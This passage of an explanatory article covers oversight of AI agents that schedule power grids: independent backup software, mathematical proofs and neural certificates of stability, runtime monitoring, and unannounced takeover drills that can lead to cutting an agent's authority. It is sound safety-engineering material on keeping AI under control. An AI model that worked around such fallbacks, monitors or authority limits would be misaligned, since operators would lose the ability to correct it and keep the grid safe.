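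Handing control straight to people could leave them with a problem they have had no time to understand, so it is safer for the backup software to take over first. If staff need 25 minutes to understand the situation and make a new schedule, the backup has to keep the grid within its limits for at least that long, even if a line is lost. The company should test this with the agent completely disconnected, because a backup that still needs the agent's forecasts is not independent.

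Fixed limits can also prevent a useful emergency action, such as the TenneT operator's temporary breach of the N-1 rule. A fully automated grid would need another way to handle such cases. Its designers could make the limit absolute and accept that the software may disconnect customers instead, or they could allow the software to break the limit under conditions they set beforehand.

### Mathematical guarantees

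Dalrymple thinks testing is inadequate for this kind of system. He cites the nuclear industry, where rules often require a dangerous failure to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening per year. A company would need about 30,000 years of operation without such a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence from its operating record alone.

He proposes a mathematical proof instead. Engineers write the safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations. The AI then has to prove that the control system will meet them under all the conditions in a model of the grid. A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the system. During operation, monitoring checks that the real grid still matches the model.

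For example, suppose a controller halves the frequency error at every step, while changes in supply and demand add an error of at most 0.1 Hz:

next error ≤ 0.5 × present error + 0.1 Hz

If the error starts at no more than 0.2 Hz, the next one is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 Hz. The same is true at every later step, so the error never exceeds 0.2 Hz. This result covers an unlimited number of sequences, which no test could run in full.

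The guarantee depends on the assumption about disturbances. If disturbances can add 0.15 Hz, the error can reach 0.25 Hz at the next step. The proof is still correct, but its assumption no longer matches the grid. Before the Iberian blackout, a proof that assumed every generator would follow the rules on reactive power could have been valid and still given no protection. Monitoring would have helped only if it had measured the shortfall early enough for a fallback to work.

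A real grid has far more variables, and a neural network is much harder to analyse than a controller that halves an error. Ammann acknowledges that it may be impossible in practice to prove directly that such a network keeps a grid stable. She suggests neural certificates as an alternative, where AI searches for a quantity that plays the same role as the 0.2 Hz bound, and a small, trusted program checks that it has the required properties. Finding the certificate may take a great deal of computing, but checking it should take much less.

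The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which studies AI for coordinating many small, flexible energy resources, says the lack of guarantees already keeps system operators from using reinforcement learning with several agents. The project is developing a safer version, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Ammann's programme is due to end in late 2027, and its plan lists proofs for grid controllers as a goal.

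### Drills without the agent

As long as people are part of the fallback, the company has to test them too. Zhang and colleagues describe drills in which staff must take over from a withdrawn AI agent. They base these on the ones grid companies already hold for equipment failures, but don't set a pass mark.

For an agent that reschedules every fifteen minutes, a reasonable test would give the staff fifteen minutes to issue a safe schedule themselves. The company could run the test unannounced in a simulator, using only the people on that shift and the conditions of a difficult day. It should run for several cycles, since a crew may manage the first schedule and then fall behind.

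The company should judge each drill separately. Suppose five crews take 11, 12, 13, 14 and 22 minutes. The average of 14.4 minutes would pass, even though one crew would have left the grid without a new schedule for seven minutes. A few successful drills are also weak evidence. Crews that fail one drill in five still have a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of passing three in a row. It takes 14 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in five.

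If the crew misses the deadline in a drill, or the simulated grid leaves its limits, the company should reduce the agent's authority until new drills succeed. But doing so immediately would give more work to people who have just shown they cannot handle it, so the company should first add staff to the shift or widen the safety margins on the lines. It can then lengthen the agent's cycle, for example from fifteen minutes to thirty, or require approval for large changes. If the drill failed because the backup software did not work, the company should repair the software before it blames the crew.

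A fully automated grid would have no staff waiting to take over, so it could not rely on this drill. An independent automatic system would have to pass the test in their place and also restore supply after a blackout.
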